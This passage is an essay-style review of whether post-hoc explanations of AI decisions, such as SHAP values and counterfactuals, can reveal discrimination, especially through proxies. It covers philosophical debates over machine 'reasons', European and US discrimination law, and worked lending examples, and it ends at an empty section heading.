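Zerilli's main example is a neural network that takes 80 facts about a prisoner and predicts whether he will reoffend. Its "beliefs" include those facts and the generalisations it has learned from past cases. One generalisation might class prisoners over 21 as high-risk if their offence scores more than 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness, and others might concern the number of past offences and behaviour in prison. Anyone who knew these rules could predict that the network would class a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence scores 7 as low-risk.

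Real systems may not be so easy to summarise. Zerilli supports the example with a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, which found that age and number of convictions predict rearrest about as accurately as a risk tool with 137 variables. Zerilli says the study showed that these two facts are enough to predict the tool's output. But two methods can be right equally often and still disagree about many individual prisoners, so the study does not show that a prisoner could use a short rule to predict his score.

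A short rule, where one is available, can be enough to expose discrimination. If the network linked Hispanic heritage, or a brother's conviction for picketing, with a high risk of crime, a prisoner could challenge his score on that basis without knowing anything about the network's layers.

Zerilli thinks machines even have an advantage here. A parole officer may have a secret connection to a prisoner and stand to gain from his release. The officer's beliefs about reoffending then won't explain what he does until somebody discovers the connection. Software of this kind has no ulterior motives, so Zerilli thinks it is safe to assume that its goal is simply to act on its beliefs. He concedes that this makes its goals rather trivial.

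In the American health study by Obermeyer and colleagues, however, the problem was the software's goal, because it predicted a patient's costs and not her illness. The software had no ulterior motive, but people could still misunderstand what it was for. This partly supports Zerilli, because "it expects her bills to be low, and it is looking for expensive patients" would have been a better explanation than a list of influential inputs. But people have to find out a system's goal and cannot assume they know it. The system's owner may also have ulterior motives. A lender that wants fewer minority customers can choose a district rule for that purpose, even though the software that applies the rule has no such motive.

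### When an explanation names the wrong factor

Rudin complained that a post-hoc explanation may cite race when the model really used age and criminal record. Zerilli agrees that this would be somewhat misleading. But he thinks the explanation would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would reflect how age and criminal record are correlated with race, partly as a result of discrimination.

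The opposite mistake is more worrying. In an example from *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022), a system relies on ethnicity, but the explanation software attributes its decisions to age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. Such an explanation could still predict most of the system's ratings. Suppose there are 500 minority prisoners, of whom 450 are under 25, and 500 others, of whom only 50 are under 25. The system rates every minority prisoner high-risk and everybody else low-risk. The explanation "It rates people high-risk if they are under 25" matches the system's rating for 450 young minority prisoners and 450 older prisoners from the other group, 90% of the total. It is wrong about the 100 people whose age is unusual for their group.

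This explanation easily meets a standard of "significantly better than chance", yet it hides the fact that the system sorts people only by ethnicity. Zerilli could reply that the standard should be stricter. He wants explanations to predict how the system responds to new inputs, so he could insist on testing them on older minority prisoners and younger majority prisoners, for whom age and ethnicity would predict different results. This test would immediately expose the false explanation, but whoever runs it must already suspect that ethnicity matters and have records of the prisoners' ethnicity.

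Zerilli lists situations in which people need to know more about how a system works than his kind of explanation tells them. One is when that explanation does not predict reliably. Another is when engineers need details of the design to repair a malfunction or improve performance. He suggests that very simple systems should also come with a full account of their workings, since what they do hardly amounts to making a decision.

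His other exception matters most for discrimination. Sometimes an explanation is accurate but nobody can interpret it, because existing knowledge cannot account for the correlation the system has found. Doctors could make sense of the link between asthma and surviving pneumonia, but an employer may find it harder to say why applicants who speak slowly do well at the company. Such a correlation may reflect real ability or past favouritism, and Zerilli accepts that even a rich explanation of the system may not settle which.

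### The case for a double standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard that Zerilli and his colleagues had attacked. They start with the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability software received a false signal from a broken sensor and pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct this. That explanation doesn't mention that the designers had let the software depend so heavily on one sensor, which is what investigators most needed to know.

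Zerilli's exception for malfunctions seems to cover this case, but Günther and Kasirzadeh also make a more general argument. Everyone in the debate agrees that important decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. Nobody can yet trace a judge's beliefs to the wiring of her brain, whereas engineers can often at least examine an algorithm's structure. They can also change it, which makes them more responsible for what it does than anyone is for how another person's mind works.

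This is a good reply to the argument from parity. We don't ask judges for brain scans partly because we would learn nothing from them, and that doesn't excuse a bank from disclosing a formula from which we would learn a lot. The invented lender should not be allowed to keep its two-input rule secret just because loan officers never had to publish theirs.

Günther and Kasirzadeh further argue that some systems have nothing that people could describe as beliefs. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures with 1,200 inputs, one of whose decisive features is

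$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

where each *x* is the colour of a pixel. No ordinary belief, such as that dogs have four legs, corresponds to this. Explanation software might offer an approximation in familiar terms, but nobody could check whether it was faithful to the feature, because nobody knows what the feature means.

Zerilli can reply that he never asked for explanations that match a system's inner workings. They only have to predict what it does, which people can check by giving it new cases. If no short explanation passes this check, his exception applies and he would ask for details of the design. So the two sides disagree less about principle than about how often a short explanation will work. Details of the design probably wouldn't help much with systems of this kind, since even the small network that predicted students' grades has 941 weights, too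 many for a person to make sense of.

### Reasons as commitments

When people explain their decisions, they are often wrong about the causes. In one experiment, researchers asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice and gave sincere reasons for a choice they had not made. Some philosophers conclude that human explanations are no better than the ones software produces.

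Peters thinks this overlooks what people do after giving a reason. Someone who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has committed herself. If she then hires an equally inexperienced person, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency, so she has an incentive to make her future decisions fit what she said. An explanation that was false when she gave it may therefore become true later. Explanation software has no such influence on the system it describes. If it gives age as the reason when the system uses ethnicity, the system will go on using ethnicity until a programmer changes it. Peters adds that if the simple explanation did control the complex system, the system would follow the simple rule, and there would be no point in having it.

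In follow-ups to the experiment that he cites, participants who saw the same faces again tended to choose the one they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In another, researchers misled people about their own rating of a political statement, and many then defended the opposite of their real view. The change in their views was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

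These studies show that people stick to choices they have defended, but not that a manager who cites experience will apply the same test to the next applicant, as Peters's argument requires. He argues that if stated reasons were unreliable, people would constantly accuse one another of inconsistency, and that such accusations are rare. But they may be rare because few people can make them, since rejected applicants hardly ever see one another's files. His argument works better for courts and hospitals, where colleagues review each other's decisions, and he says it is strongest there. He also acknowledges that nobody has directly compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions, and that professionals can absorb prejudices from their surroundings as easily as good habits.

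Even when the commitment works, it comes too late for the person who received the false reason and protects only later applicants. A computer system also has a kind of consistency that people lack, because the same model will treat the same file tomorrow exactly as it does today. But it does not tend to change its behavior to match a mistaken description of itself.

Peters therefore warns that people may trust software that phrases its output the way a doctor phrases her reasons. They trust the doctor's reasons partly because they assume she will stand by them. An organisation can supply the commitment that the software lacks by promising to follow the rule it has stated and changing the system if the system breaks that rule. Peters has since become more optimistic about explainable AI. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024), which is about AI in science, argues that explainable AI can provide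 public reasons that justify the outputs of opaque systems.

### Causes without reasons

Joris Graff rejects Zerilli's position more completely. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (Graff, 2025) sorts theories of reasons into two families and argues that explanation methods fail under both.

According to one family of theories, a person's reasons are states or dispositions that cause her to act as she does. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of his debts has such a state, which includes the attitude that his debts count against lending. Graff thinks it is unclear how anything inside an opaque model could amount to an attitude that one thing counts for or against another.

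According to the other family of theories, to give a person's reasons is to interpret her action and show what seemed good about it from her point of view. Whoever offers the interpretation must be able to answer further questions truthfully. If the officer says that debts matter, we can ask why, and she might answer that people with large debts tend to miss payments and that she wants to protect the bank. Graff argues that this only makes sense for someone with recognisable beliefs and concerns, which opaque models do not have. He concludes that explanation methods are better understood as giving causes, and that calling these causes reasons may lead people to rely on them too much.

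Zerilli could accept most of this. He does not claim that machines literally have beliefs, and he allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs would do just as well if it were short and predicted accurately. But this concession weakens his position considerably. Assuming that the chess computer wants to win lets an opponent predict its moves in positions nobody has seen before, but the parole network's outputs can be predicted from its learned rules alone, and adding that the network believes those rules doesn't improve the predictions. Similarly, saying that an image classifier believes snow indicates a wolf adds nothing to saying that snow makes it answer "wolf". So for systems that only sort or score people, Graff seems right that the explanations are causal, and Zerilli seems right that causal explanations can be enough to show that a decision was bad.

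When software gives the explanation, people lose the chance to ask a follow-up question. An applicant who hears that she was refused because she lives in district D will want to know why that should matter, and only the lender can tell her. Taylor compares asking software for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on her. The Canadian commentator Stephen Downes quotes this passage and remarks that humans are not really the rational beings she describes either.

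It is also possible to find meaning inside a machine without treating it as an agent. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) invent a bank customer called Lucie, who cannot get a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. She points to a number in the middle of the network and asks what it means about her. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. Cappelen and Dever suggest that outside facts, such as the network's history, can give its states meaning, much as the history of a name helps determine whom it refers to. If they are right, a state of the network could be about race even though nobody had put race into it. That would be useful to know, but it would not make race the network's reason, just as a thermometer has no reason for showing 20 degrees.

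Language models complicate the issue of whether a system without intentions can give reasons, because they can keep answering follow-up questions. Experiments are needed to test whether their answers describe what determined the decision.

### Asking for a justification instead

If machines have no reasons of their own, people could stop asking for such reasons, as Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) recommend in *Justifiability and AI*. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act whether or not anyone had them in mind. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease but can't be bothered to see a doctor, so he donates blood, knowing that the service will test it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because he put other people at risk.

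In their view, methods such as SHAP are presented as giving motivating reasons but cannot do so. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can provide even for an opaque system. They compare this to an appeal court, which examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what actually motivated her. This kind of justification resembles Vredenburgh's normative explanation, which gives the reasons in favour of a rule.

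They imagine a queue of 100 patients for donated organs. Half are black, in their twenties and in good health, and half are white, in their fifties and in poor health. An algorithm puts every white patient ahead of every black one. Tom, who is black, is in 57th place. This queue would be extremely hard to justify, and people can see that without knowing how the algorithm works. Understanding an algorithm also might not give people more reason to trust it. If an otherwise fair algorithm cut people's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, it would not deserve more trust just because it was fully transparent and everyone could see that rule.

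Babic and colleagues insist that people, not software, must justify decisions. People allocating organs would weigh how badly each patient needs one, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would add, and they might also hold that race must never count. Software can collect the relevant facts but cannot settle which values the decision should rest on. Having to justify a decision also makes those in charge stop and think, and gives others something to criticise.

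This suits indirect discrimination well, because the law already requires a justification there. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, describes software that scores job applicants by comparing them with previously successful ones. It gives higher scores to people who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. The employer can say that high scorers later earn good reviews and quick promotion. But if managers unconsciously prefer men, the software may only have learned their preferences. Kelly-Lyth argues that courts could refuse to accept accuracy as a justification and require the employer to explain why these traits are relevant to the job. An employer could not do that without knowing which traits the software uses.

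Direct discrimination is a more serious difficulty. A court may be able to think of excellent reasons for a decision that somebody actually made because of race. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. They call this an extreme exception, but somebody who suspects discrimination normally has the same kind of question about how the decision was made. Their rule that race must never count also concerns how the decision was made, so the final order of the queue cannot show whether race counted.

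They could answer that an outcome test is enough here. If the hospital changes Tom's recorded race and he stays in 57th place, it has some evidence, without any post-hoc explanation, that his recorded race did not affect his place, although his race could still matter through a proxy. They also favour readable models where available. So their argument is against post-hoc explanations, and it gives no reason to stop asking how a system reached its decisions.

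### Bias without a motive

This matters for discrimination because many people think of it as something bigots do. If discrimination is wrong because of a bad motive, such as contempt for a group, then software cannot discriminate wrongfully. A bias it picked up from old records without anyone's knowledge would be an unfortunate accident.

Someone who holds this view can still blame people. A lender that never checks whether its software treats minorities worse may be indifferent to them, and indifference is also a bad attitude. Many real cases fit this description, including institutions that ignored complaints for years. But a careful lender whose checks missed the problem does not fit it, and a family refused a loan by that lender would hardly agree that nothing wrong had happened to them.

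The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as less worthy than others. An act can demean people because of what it expresses in a particular society, whatever the person behind it was thinking. The pylons in Gizdova mahala are a good example, since everyone in town could see that the company treated the whole district as thieves. It is less clear what a penalty in a credit model expresses when nobody knows it is there. One could say that the penalty demeans people all along and an explanation only reveals this, or that it begins to demean them when the lender finds out about it and keeps using it.

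Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, another philosopher, holds that when discrimination is bad, it is bad because it makes people worse off. Machine bias fits this account easily, since it can harm people without anyone intending or noticing it, and testers can measure it by comparing results. The account is less convincing about people who lose nothing. Suppose a resident of district D earns 15 thousand. The invented lender gives her −1.5 points and would have given her 1.5 if she had lived elsewhere. A loan requires 2 points, so it would have refused her either way. The district rule did not change the outcome of this application, but she could reasonably resent it.

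People can easily pick the account of discrimination that suits the method they already favour. Those who think harm is what matters will mostly want outcome tests, and will see little need for explanations except where they help to reduce harm. Hellman's account requires knowing the rule and its history. Judging motives requires evidence about people that no analysis of the model can provide, such as emails and minutes from when the institution bought the system.

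### Intent in American and European law

The law does not have to follow any of these philosophers, and legal systems differ. In the United States, a claim of disparate treatment requires proof of intent, but not of hostility. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against Johnson Controls, a battery manufacturer that had barred fertile women from jobs involving lead in order to protect unborn children. The company meant well, but it had deliberately treated women differently. An American employer that knowingly uses sex as an input would be in a similar position. If its software has learned to mark women down through some combination of other inputs, and nobody at the company knows, it is hard to identify any intent. The rejected women would have to rely on a claim of disparate impact.

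The test in European law is whether the treatment was on grounds of a protected attribute, and this does not require intent. In 1990 the Court of Justice decided the case of Elisabeth Dekker. A Dutch training centre had refused to hire her because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her leave. The centre considered her the best candidate and had nothing against women. The court still found direct discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant.

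In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that some biased algorithms fall under the same rule. Most lawyers had treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, since computers apply neutral-looking criteria without intent. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors consider this view legally mistaken and undesirable. A model that marks applicants down for a career gap might be neutral, but marking them down for maternity leave looks much like what the Dutch training centre did.

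The classification matters in practice because, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, an employer can try to justify indirect discrimination but generally not direct discrimination. They propose tests for finding algorithms that discriminate directly by their nature. Under European employment law, an employer using such an algorithm could not defend it by showing that it was accurate. The employer would have to show that the attribute was a genuine requirement of the job, which is rarely possible.

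Some lawyers would define direct discrimination differently. In *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Campbell and Smith (2022) propose that somebody discriminates directly if he treats a person badly and regards her protected attribute as a reason to do so. If Graff is right, software does not regard anything as a reason, so on this test a bias that it learned by itself could be direct discrimination only through the people who use it.

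Unconscious bias in humans gives some reason to doubt this proposal. Kelly-Lyth notes that a British employee can claim direct discrimination if her manager's implicit bias affected a decision, even if he never thought of her sex as a reason, and that the EU's court has been less explicit on this point. If a manager can discriminate directly without being aware of it, it seems odd to require conscious reasons once software trained on his decisions replaces him. Campbell and Smith could reply that the manager did regard her sex as a factor without realising it, but they could not say anything similar about the software.

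### Whose reasons count

Even when software has no reasons, the people behind it may have them. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, somebody decided that citizenship should be a risk factor. A court would want to know the designers' reasons, which would be in the tax authorities' records if they were recorded at all.

They are harder to find in the case of Lucie's mortgage. Cappelen and Dever describe a network trained to reproduce the scores that human assessors had given to millions of earlier customers. Suppose that many of those assessors thought women were bad with money. The network would have learned to give women lower scores, even though its programmers wanted only to match the data and the bank wanted only a cheap way to assess credit. The assessors whose prejudice would explain Lucie's score of 550 had never heard of her.

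In other cases, nobody may have intended the discrimination. No one in Amsterdam wanted the bias against women that Smart Check showed in its pilot, so searching for someone's reason for it would be pointless. The women wrongly flagged still had as good a complaint as anyone else.

It therefore makes sense to put the question to whoever uses the system. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog argues that public agencies should explain automated decisions to the same standard as human ones, because this keeps the agency fully responsible however it decides and lets people question the decision in ordinary language. For employers in Britain, *Automated management digital discrimination and the Equality Act 2010* concludes that existing law can handle most discrimination by automated management. Babic and colleagues likewise say that the people responsible for an unjustified decision are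 to blame for it.

An institution can also acquire reasons it did not have at the start. In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice asked whether the company had introduced or maintained the practice for reasons relating to ethnic origin, so introducing a practice innocently is not enough. A bank may buy software without knowing that it penalises district D. Once an auditor tells the bank about the penalty and who lives there, the bank has to decide whether to keep the penalty, and if it does, a regulator can ask why.

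## Whether an explanation can expose discrimination through a proxy

To show that a bank discriminates by penalising district D, an auditor has to find the penalty and establish whom it affects. An explanation of a single refusal can help only with finding the penalty.

### Averaging explanations by group

Suppose the invented lender receives equally many applications from a racial minority and from the majority. Both groups earn 40 thousand on average, but 80% of minority applicants live in D, compared with 10% of majority applicants. So 45% of all applicants live there, as before. The district's SHAP value is −1.65 for everyone in D and 3 × 0.45 = +1.35 for everyone else. A refused applicant from D can see that her district counted against her. But race is not an input, so if the explanations list it, race has a SHAP value of zero for her and every other refused applicant.

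Somebody who has all the explanations, and knows each applicant's race, can average the district's share within each group:

- minority: 0.8 × (−1.65) + 0.2 × 1.35 = −1.05
- majority: 0.1 × (−1.65) + 0.9 × 1.35 = +1.05

The gap is 2.1 points, which is more than the 2 points an applicant needs for a loan. Income's average share is zero in both groups, so the district accounts for the whole gap. The gap appears only when somebody pools the individual explanations and sorts them by race.

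The pool also has to include people who got their loans. If every applicant earns exactly 40 thousand, the lender refuses everybody in D and nobody else. An adviser who collects letters from refused applicants will then find −1.65 for the district in every letter, whatever the applicant's race, so the two groups have the same average and the gap disappears. She would still notice eight times as many minority applicants as others, but she could have counted them without any explanations.

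An outcome test would also find the gap, since minority applicants score 1.6 on average and the others 3.7. The explanations also show that the gap comes from the district. If the lender had no district rule and minority applicants earned 21 thousand less on average, the scores would differ by the same 2.1 points, but the pooled explanations would attribute the gap to income, and the lender would have to justify a different rule.

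Pooling can reveal a problem even when average scores look equal. If minority applicants earned 21 thousand more than the others, their incomes would cancel out the district rule. The pooled shares would still show a 2.1-point gap against them from the district and a 2.1-point gap in their favour from income. The SHAP software tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* simulates a case like this with 10,000 loan applicants. The records left out some of the women's job history, which made women look riskier, and some of their defaults, which made them look safer. Average predicted risk did not differ measurably between the sexes, but the pooled SHAP values revealed both errors.

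The missing defaults affected the model only because its inputs included a proxy for sex, an invented "brand X purchase score". Without that score, the same faulty records produced no gap, because none of the other inputs was related to sex. The tutorial also simulates a case in which women's incomes are under-reported. The pooled values correctly point to income, but the tutorial warns that SHAP cannot distinguish under-reported incomes from incomes that are really lower.

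In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) show that an explanation can give a protected attribute no credit even when most of the disparity between groups remains. They used a standard dataset to predict from personal details whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year, and compared a model that used sex with a version that did not depend on it. Sex got no credit in the second version, but the two versions agreed on more than 98% of the people in the test data. The gap between the sexes in favourable predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because the second version relied on marital status and family relationship instead.

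Begley and colleagues recommend dividing the gap itself among the inputs, so that their shares add up to the whole difference between the groups. If a model's owner replaces one input with another, the total will fall only if the gap does. The method also showed that removing a proxy might make a model less accurate. In the original model, marital status contributed a lot to the gap, but it also contributed more to accuracy than any other input. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) develops a similar method, which tests whether a model meets a chosen standard of fairness and attributes any shortfall to particular inputs.

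### Guessing the group from the explanation

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) turn pooling into a statistical test in *Beyond Demographic Parity*. They train a second model to guess each person's group using only the first model's SHAP values. If the second model can do no better than chance, they say that the first treats the groups equally. The invented lender would fail this test, because a model that guesses "minority" whenever the district's share is −1.65 would correctly classify 80% of minority applicants and 90% of the others.

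The test was tried on models that predicted income from US census data, with race as the protected attribute. It sometimes found differences that a comparison of the predictions had missed. Education stood out as a proxy for race, while weekly working hours mattered much less.

Ferrara, a co-author, has since written that if the second model beats chance, this proves that the first treats groups differently. That seems too strong. A lender that scored people on income alone would fail the test whenever the groups had different incomes, even though it applied the same formula to everyone. The test detects inputs that the model uses and that differ between groups, but someone still has to decide whether the lender may use them.

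Looking for such differences in SHAP values is still better than looking for them in the applicants' files. In one simulation, the model did not use an input that was related to the protected attribute. A test of the inputs raised a false alarm, but a test of the SHAP values did not.

### Credit for an input the model does not use

The lender's explanations give race a value of zero because they use the interventional version of SHAP. An auditor who knows people's race can instead include it in the conditional version, which averages only over applicants who share the known details. Race will then usually get a nonzero value, even though it isn't an input to the model.

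For simplicity, this example assumes that income is unrelated to race and district. Before the auditor knows anything about the refused applicant, her expected score is 2.65. Learning that she belongs to the minority lowers it to 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6, because most minority applicants live in D. Learning that she lives in D then lowers it to 1. If the auditor learns her district first, the expected score falls to 1, and learning her race then changes nothing. Averaging each factor's effect over the two orders gives (−1.05 + 0) / 2 = −0.525 for race and (−0.6 − 1.65) / 2 = −1.125 for district.

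Her neighbour in D earns the same but belongs to the majority. The two versions explain their refusals as follows:

| | Interventional, both applicants | Conditional, minority applicant | Conditional, majority neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | −0.525 | +0.525 |
| District | −1.65 | −1.125 | −2.175 |
| Income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lender treated both applicants identically, taking three points off each score and refusing both loans. Someone who read only the conditional explanations might think the lender had counted her race against her and his race in his favor.

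The interventional version describes what the formula does with an input. The conditional version describes how much knowing a fact about somebody changes the best guess of their score, whether or not the formula uses that fact. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions always agree only if all the inputs are independent of one another. When there is a proxy, the inputs are not independent, so the versions can disagree.

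Researchers disagree about whether to prefer the conditional or the interventional version of Shapley values. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a model that uses only one of its two inputs. The conditional version credits the unused input whenever the two are correlated, which the paper considers misleading. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) suggests the interventional version for a loan applicant who wants to know what would directly improve her chances. But *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the conditional version can reveal hidden dependencies.

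*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that both versions have serious problems. The conditional version requires knowing how every possible set of inputs relates to the rest, and with 20 inputs there are over a million sets. The result also depends on which facts the auditor lists. In the example, the district's share shrank from −1.65 to −1.125 only because the auditor added race to the calculation, so two audits of the same model could produce different figures. The interventional version has to run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the outputs for them may be meaningless.

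For an auditor looking for discrimination, the interventional version seems to describe what the lender did better, while a conditional share for race is a useful warning that race and score are correlated. Common software won't give this warning by default. As Kumar and colleagues explain, one popular SHAP program assumes in practice that the inputs are unrelated, and another, designed for decision trees, has no information about facts outside the model. Both will give race a share of zero if the model does not use it.

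Even a zero from the conditional version does not prove that groups get equal results. In an example based on one from Mougan and colleagues, a model gives scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. Everyone who scores −2 or 2 belongs to the first group, and everyone who scores −1 or 1 belongs to the second. Both groups average zero, so knowing someone's group does not change their expected score, and both versions assign group membership a value of zero. But if the pass mark is 1.5, half of the first group passes and nobody in the second does.

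The choice of version may matter less for pooled explanations. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compared the two versions on a linear model and found negligible differences in how well the SHAP values predicted a protected attribute.

### Facts that guarantee the decision

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for proxies with a different kind of explanation, which lists facts about a person that guarantee the decision whatever else is true of them, and includes no unnecessary facts. For the refused applicant, the list is "lives in D and earns 40 thousand", since neither fact would be enough alone. For a resident of D who earns 15 thousand, it is just "earns 15 thousand", because the lender would have refused her at that income wherever she lived.

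A decision can have several such sufficient explanations. It depends directly on a protected attribute if changing only that attribute would reverse it. Earlier research proved that this is the case exactly when every sufficient explanation includes the attribute. None of the lender's explanations includes race, so by this test its decision does not depend directly on race.

Sonna and Grastien therefore add background knowledge, the constraints that all real people satisfy. They also count an explanation as biased if it leaves out the protected attribute but all the real people it fits have the same value of that attribute. A decision is biased if all of its sufficient explanations are biased in one of these two ways.

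Sonna and Grastien have a good reason for extending the test. Suppose that everybody in D belonged to the minority and nobody elsewhere did. A rule against D and a rule against the minority would then refuse exactly the same people. The original test would classify only one of them as discriminatory, and only because the rules would treat applicants who do not exist differently. Sonna and Grastien prove that such a pair of models can exist whenever there is a proxy in their sense.

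Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a man whom a small neural network rates as a good credit risk. The explanation consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, the purpose of the new loan (a car) and his marital status (single). It does not mention gender, but it fits only men, because the data, a simplified version of a well-known German credit dataset, contain no single woman who wanted a loan for a car. Sonna and Grastien conclude that Yahya benefited from proxy discrimination. However, they present only one explanation of his rating, and their definition requires every explanation of it to be biased.

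They nevertheless consider the decision fair, because a woman they treat as Yahya's counterpart would also get a good rating. She matches him in age, savings and length of last loan but is not single. Their conclusion depends on an assumption about which women are equivalent to which men. Somebody has to supply that assumption, and people who disagree about fairness will probably disagree about the assumption too.

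The test's biggest limitation is that it requires certainty. In the lender's pool, one in nine applicants from D belongs to the majority. The explanation "lives in D and earns 40 thousand" therefore fits people from both groups, and the test finds no proxy discrimination. The result would be the same if 99% of the district's applicants belonged to the minority. Most real proxies, including postcodes, have some exceptions.

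The test can also raise false alarms. It may be a coincidence that no single woman in a dataset wanted a car loan, and one new applicant could disprove the supposed constraint. Sonna and Grastien present their work as a proof of concept and say that larger studies should follow. Their data reduce each person to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether their age is above the median.

### What a single explanation rules out

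Most refused applicants have only their own letter. The theorems of Günther and colleagues imply that that letter may reveal nothing certain about how a complex model would have treated someone else.

To see why, suppose a second lender uses the same formula as the first but keeps a secret list of 1,000 people whom it treats differently. It identifies each person by their income to the penny and the exact values of several other numerical inputs. SHAP averages over a vast range of possible applicants, and 1,000 exact points make no difference to those averages. The refused applicant would get the same SHAP values from either lender, so she cannot tell from them whether her neighbour is on a list. A decision tree of unlimited depth can contain such a list, with a tiny box around each person's input values.

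To make this precise, Günther and colleagues start with the set 𝓕 of all models that the applicant considers possible, given what she knows. Once she learns the decision, only the models that agree with it remain, and these form the set 𝓕<sub>predict</sub>. The explanation reduces this to 𝓕<sub>explain</sub>, the models that would also have produced the same explanation. Now pick a random sample *S* of *n* other people and write 𝓕|<sub>S</sub> for all the combinations of results that models in 𝓕 could give them. The explanation is informative for samples of that size if

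$$\Pr_{S}\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) > 0$$

The explanation must have some chance of excluding at least one combination of results that the decision alone left open. Excluding some models isn't enough, because the remaining ones may be able to produce all the same results for real people.

The theorems cover several common kinds of explanation for data in tables:

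| Explanation | Rules out nothing if the model may be | Becomes informative if |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, interventional version | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees | the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth |
| Ordinary counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the reader knows a limit on the depth, or knows how fast the score can change and what score the counterfactual gets |
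| Gradient (how fast the score changes with each input) | any smooth function | the reader knows that this rate is limited and cannot itself change abruptly |
| Anchor (a rule that fits the applicant and usually gives the same decision) | a decision tree of any depth | the reader knows a limit on the depth, or the rule has no exceptions |

The row for SHAP includes sums of trees, so knowing that a score is a plain sum is not always enough. If the points given for income can jump up and down without limit, we can't use the points at 40,000 to infer the points at 40,001. The lender's district variable is easier because it has only two possible values, so if the score is a sum, everybody in D must have lost the same number of points for being there.

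The success of pooling is consistent with the theorems, which also hold for any finite number of explanations. The theorems concern what a reader can rule out with certainty about people outside the pool, whereas the averages of −1.05 and +1.05 describe the people in it. If the pool is a random sample of applicants, the averages are also good estimates for everybody else, though they could be wrong. People who chose to complain are not a random sample, so an adviser who relies on a pool of them has less reason for confidence.

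The theorems assume that the lender is honest, wants to help and calculates every explanation exactly. They do not show that explanations are false, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for tasks such as finding errors in code. Few real lenders keep secret lists, but an ordinary complex model can also treat similar people differently for no obvious reason, and an applicant does not know how often the model assessing her does this.

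Günther and colleagues suggest telling people about the model's complexity along with the explanation. A lender could easily do this, but it might not help much. A tree with 20 levels of questions can sort people into more than a million groups. Knowing that limit makes a SHAP explanation informative in the formal sense, but the explanation may still rule out very little that matters to the applicant. She would also have to trust the lender's description of its own model.

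### Who chooses the explanation

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. Engineers looking for a fault in their own model all want the most useful explanation. But a bank and a customer who suspects it of discrimination have opposing interests, and the bank usually produces the explanation.

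This matters more because, as Bordt and colleagues show, a decision often has no single correct explanation. In the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. On another dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but even when they agreed about a person, their SHAP values could be quite different. They also found that the SHAP values of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random answers.

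Different explanation methods also give different results. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which each method ranked the inputs for each prediction by importance. The median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The explanation also depends on the comparison group. The refused applicant's district share is zero instead of −1.65 if the comparison is only with other residents of D, because they all lose the same three points. Both figures are correct. In a similar example by Bordt and colleagues, changing the comparison group moved almost all of the credit from one input to another.

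A lender can therefore choose the explanation that suits it without saying anything false, and a court would find it hard to show that another explanation was more correct. Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated, but the problem Bordt and colleagues describe would remain even if none were, because someone has to choose a method, its settings and a comparison group. The law usually leaves these choices to the party that has a reason to hide discrimination.

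They conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the lender's explanations. To check whether an explanation matches the model, she must be able to submit test cases and see the decisions. With that access, she can test for discrimination directly.

This advice is convincing for a regulator, but it doesn't help an applicant who has no such access. It also allows the examiner to use explanation methods herself. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that her tests may resemble some of these methods, but they care most that she designs and runs the tests. A regulator would avoid most of their objection if it calculated SHAP values for all of a lender's applicants and chose the comparison group itself.

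### Evidence that would settle the question

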